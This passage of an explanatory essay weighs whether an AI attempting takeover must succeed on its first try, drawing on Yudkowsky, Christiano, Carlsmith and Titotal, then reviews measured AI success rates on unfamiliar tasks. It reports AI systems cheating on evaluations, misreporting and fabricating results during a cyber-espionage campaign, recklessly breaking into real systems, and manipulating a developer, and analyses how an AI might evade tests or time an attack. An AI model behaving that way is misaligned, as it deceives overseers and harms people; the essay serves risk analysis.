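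Skeptics have applied this argument to the AI itself. In the comments on *We will be around in 30 years*, a 2022 post that doubted Yudkowsky's forecast, Gunnar Zarncke wrote that "The AGI has the same problem as we have". If an AI tries to take over and fails, people may shut it down, so its attempt must also work the first time. Zarncke added that the AI can't be sure that what it has read about the world is true, so it would have to check by experiment without anyone noticing.

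The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that a person who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try at not being poisoned. Nobody worries about it, because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People do sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practicing in settings that are safer but similar enough to teach them what they need. Much of the worry about alignment is that no safe setting will be similar enough.

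In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that people have a single critical try at alignment. He rejects the second, that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before that try, because researchers can study weaker AI systems and build small models of the failures they fear. He thinks the greater danger is that nothing will force companies to solve the problem before they go ahead.

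The same distinction weakens the symmetry argument. An AI may get only one chance to take over, but it could learn a great deal beforehand by doing science, running businesses and dealing with people. Anyone who expects human engineers to learn enough from safer practice has to explain why an AI couldn't do the same.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Yudkowsky and Soares partly explain why people would learn less from testing an AI. They compare it to making a coworker named Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI may likewise notice whether it has a real chance to take over and behave differently when it does, so the test subject itself can create a gap between the test and real conditions.

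The physical part of a takeover may be easier to test than alignment is, because steel and proteins can't deceive a tester as an AI might. The human part may not be easier to test. Governments that ignored small incidents might react quite differently to an open attack, as Ukraine did in 2022, and an AI could not fully rehearse that reaction without starting such an attack.

People and an AI would also differ in what they know about timing. Carlsmith says the first critical try comes when an AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower everyone. By that definition, an AI with the advantage has no first-try problem. The symmetry argument can still show that the advantage may come later than Yudkowsky expects, or that an AI may have it without knowing. An AI that wrongly thinks it has the advantage will attack and fail. Carlsmith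 warns that people, too, won't necessarily know when their critical try is happening, whereas a patient AI could choose when to act.

If one AI fails, developers may build another, so people have to survive every serious attempt. But they can also learn from each failure, as Ukrainian engineers learned from Sandworm's attacks on the power grid.

A plan's chance of success also depends on how many things have to go right. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky imagined that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to win. Researchers notice 12 of them early and correctly predict six more. The last six take them by surprise, a third of their solutions fail, and everyone dies. A critic replied that people should design safeguards so that any one of them is enough. If three independent safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 30 percent, but the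 chance that at least one does is about 96 percent. That calculation would be wrong if a single flaw could defeat all three safeguards, and an AI looking for weaknesses might well find such a flaw. The same arithmetic applies to the AI's plan, which is much more likely to fail if every step must work than if it has independent backups.

Most of this debate concerns a single AI that could win by itself. Carlsmith also describes groups of AIs that could win by coordinating, and AIs that each seek power separately until people have none left. If that last process is slow, no single attack has to work the first time, so debut failures would protect people much less. However, Carlsmith notes that a slower process gives people more time to notice and correct it.

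### Failed attempts as warnings

If trials are necessary and some AIs misjudge their chances, people may get warnings. In a simple model by Titotal, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how long they must prepare before attacking. They need 10 years, and their estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of two. The least patient AI attacks first, typically after less than four years, long before it is ready. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years. With three, it has a fair chance of coming on time.

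In the model, the guesses are independent, but many copies of one AI would probably make the same mistake, so a thousand copies might behave more like a single planner. An AI could also allow for its own uncertainty by waiting longer. Titotal answers that only one AI has to be overconfident, and that an AI expecting a replacement soon might accept poor odds. That is plausible if developers release many different systems, but less so if a few very capable ones dominate.

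A warning also has to change what people do. Titotal expects even a fairly small deliberate attack to lead to regulation and more safety research. A company might instead suppress only the behavior that caused the trouble and keep selling the product, leaving a fault that is harder to see.

Christiano gives another reason to doubt that a single advanced AI would attack suddenly. He thinks that before any AI can build decisive nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones will either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in "more boring ways". He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers train AI to do impressive things. If he is right, a superior planner would face opponents with strong AI of their own. Christiano still thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt AI coup, and he agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control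 if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm.

### What each side has to assume

To win quickly without trials that would give it away, an AI needs at least one decisive plan that relies only on facts already recorded or facts it can learn without causing alarm. It must also be able to tell that plan from the many that merely look good, and its opponents must not have AI that can spot or stop it. Yudkowsky's broader claim that people would lose doesn't depend on all of these assumptions, because an AI that can keep gaining power while people let it experiment doesn't need a perfect first attempt.

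The skeptics need to show that every workable plan would require trials, which is much harder than finding a flaw in one plan. Titotal gives a more than 99 percent chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan is beyond practical calculation, but says this doesn't rule out other ways to take over the world. Skeptics who think the need for trials would prevent a takeover, rather than only delay it, also have to assume that people would recognize the trials and stop them in time.

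## How AI systems do on first attempts at unfamiliar tasks

Today's AI systems are far short of superintelligence, but researchers have measured how often they succeed at work they haven't done before. Their success rate depends heavily on whether they can check their work before anyone else sees it.

### Mathematics and software

Mathematics is unusually well suited to private trials because an AI can try thousands of arguments, check each step against fixed rules, discard the failures and show others only an argument that works.

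Software is nearly as good. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The old program is an excellent test bed for this kind of job because anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the results.

Private checks help only if they measure the right thing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. An AI that cheats when it rehearses a plan could end up with one that has never actually worked.

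### How long a task AI can finish

METR is best known for measuring the "time horizons" of AI agents. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and has an AI agent attempt each task about six times. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 or 80 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and that the AI usually finishes them much sooner.

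In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. METR published new measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

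The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. METR's earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the earlier horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

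### A constant rate of failure

Half the time is not good enough for an attack that has to work on the first attempt. Toby Ord, one of the risk researchers who wrote about Castle Bravo, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at higher success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon, much as a radioactive material decays:

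chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

where t is the length of the task and H is the horizon at 50 percent. The formula makes high reliability very expensive. The last column of the table assumes that the 50 percent horizon is a 40-hour week.

| Chance of success | Length of task, as a share of H | If H is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 6 hours |
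| 99% | 1.4% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 3.5 minutes |

The formula fits the evidence only roughly. It predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25 minutes. METR's method may explain some of the difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and could double their 80 percent horizons.

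In OpenAI's own research, its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, they should have finished about 21 percent of tasks twice as long, but they finished 35 percent.

A likely explanation is that some tasks are much harder for the agents than others of the same length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with a task the AI always fails. But an AI able to predict which tasks it would always get right could attempt only those and be far more reliable than its average suggests. This matters for the argument about robust plans because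 an attacker needs only one plan that works.

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. Even a perfect score on all 230 tasks in the earlier set would fall short of the 299 straight successes needed to show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence.

### Work that people have to judge

AI does worse when a computer can't check the answer. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

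AI systems show a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's agents in its own research, ranging from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

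Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent success. On real work, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same companies' models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI ability, not from direct measurements by METR. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would hold down the 80 percent horizon however good the AI was. Even an error of a factor of five would leave a large gap.

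Planning a novel attack is more like this kind of work than like mathematics. An AI planner can test its code in private, but it has to judge how a government will respond without being able to test that judgment first.

### Proteins in the laboratory

Designers of new proteins use programs like AlphaFold to predict each protein's shape and throw out designs that look wrong, but somebody still has to make the remaining proteins to see what they do.

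In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported first-round results for Chai-2, an AI system that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognize invaders. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* describes making up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. About 16 percent of the designs stuck to their target, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computer methods. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported a higher average success rate, 46 percent, for BindCraft, a system that designs simpler proteins that stick to a target. Its success rates on individual targets ranged from 10 to 100 percent.

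Chai-2 produced at least one successful design for only half the targets. If each design had an independent 16 percent chance of success, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success 97 percent of the time. Like GPT-5's failures, Chai-2's were concentrated in particular problems, so making more designs for a difficult target may not help much.

A company can tolerate these failures because it can choose another target or run a second round. A machine built from many new proteins would leave less room for failure. If it needed binders for ten targets as hard as Chai-2's, a single batch for each target would produce all ten binders in only about one in a thousand attempts. An AI could choose easier targets or adjust the design after each round, but every round takes place in a laboratory, where somebody might ask what the proteins are for. Even a protein that sticks to its target may be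 unstable or stick to other things.

### Predicting an experiment

An AI that could reliably predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better. A model they trained for the task, which could look up earlier papers, was right 77 percent of the time, while general-purpose models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, the trained model was right 64 percent of the time and human experts 49 percent. On unpublished ideas, the trained model was also right 64 percent of the time.

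The unpublished ideas are the closest to a debut, and the model was right on those less than two-thirds of the time. Models scored higher in neuroscience, where Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models and experts to tell real study summaries from copies with altered results. The models averaged 81 percent and the experts 63 percent. But each question supplied two possible results, one of them correct, and an inventor has to think of the possibilities first.

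These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but they would need to be much more accurate. If a plan depended on ten independent predictions of this kind, a model that was right 77 percent of the time would get all ten right in only about 7 percent of cases.

### Simulated and real networks

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In the first published results, in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among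 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

By May, Mythos Preview was completing the attack on the simulated company network in 6 attempts out of 10. It also became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 attempts out of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The industrial attack has only seven steps. If all the steps in each test were independent and equally hard, the model would have succeeded at 98 percent of the steps on the company network but only 84 percent on the industrial one. So an attack with fewer steps isn't necessarily easier, and industrial equipment remains hard for AI, as it was for the people behind Stuxnet and Industroyer.

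Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so mistakes only slowed the model down. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that it already had access to.

An AI system had already misreported its own results in a real campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used Claude to spy on about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in September and closed the group's accounts. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the human operators had to check its findings.

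In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real systems by mistake. The company described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

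These incidents are some of the best evidence that skill can carry over from tests to reality, because the models had not rehearsed on the systems they entered. But they don't give a success rate, since a list of break-ins omits the systems that kept the models out. They also show a weakness in a would-be attacker, which is that a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation has little reason to be careful, so somebody may notice the intrusion.

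In a separate incident in July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, had tried to manipulate a real programmer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Defenders have an advantage in private testing because they own the real system and can copy it exactly. AISI had models spend two weeks looking for security mistakes in a copy of its research platform, and the models helped staff find and fix several real ones.

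### Battle plans

The US Air Force has been testing AI planners against its own staff in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, in August 2025, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battlefield problems in an hour.

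A general told reporters that not all of these plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, in one case a single change to the software would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute checking each option would need five hours per problem, which would use up the time the software had saved.

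The third experiment went better. According to the US Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the best program produced plans in less than a minute, and 97 percent of them were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors. One lieutenant who took part told the Air Force that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

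The 97 percent figure is for the best program, so the typical one presumably did worse. More importantly, "workable" was a judgment about a plan on paper. Nobody carried the plans out against an enemy, and Germany's plan of 1914 would probably have passed the same kind of test. The software could check in private whether an aircraft had enough fuel for its route, but not whether the other side would be where the plan expected.

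### Much stronger systems

If the horizon is now 40 hours at 50 percent success and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, Ord's formula implies that AI will be able to do a week's work with 99 percent reliability by about September 2028. This projection applies to well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check, and it assumes that the trend continues and that the formula holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

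These results could understate or overstate how dangerous a much stronger AI would be. Testers chose most of the tasks, while an AI planning an attack could choose a problem that suited it and wait until it was ready. But most of the tests had no opponent who could respond, and none required an AI to keep what it had won.

A success rate also doesn't show why the failures happened. Chai-2 found no antibody for half its targets. A better designer might have succeeded with the same information, or someone might first have had to measure something about those targets. Tracing each failure to its cause, as engineers did for the factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied, would give better evidence about a superintelligence than success rates.
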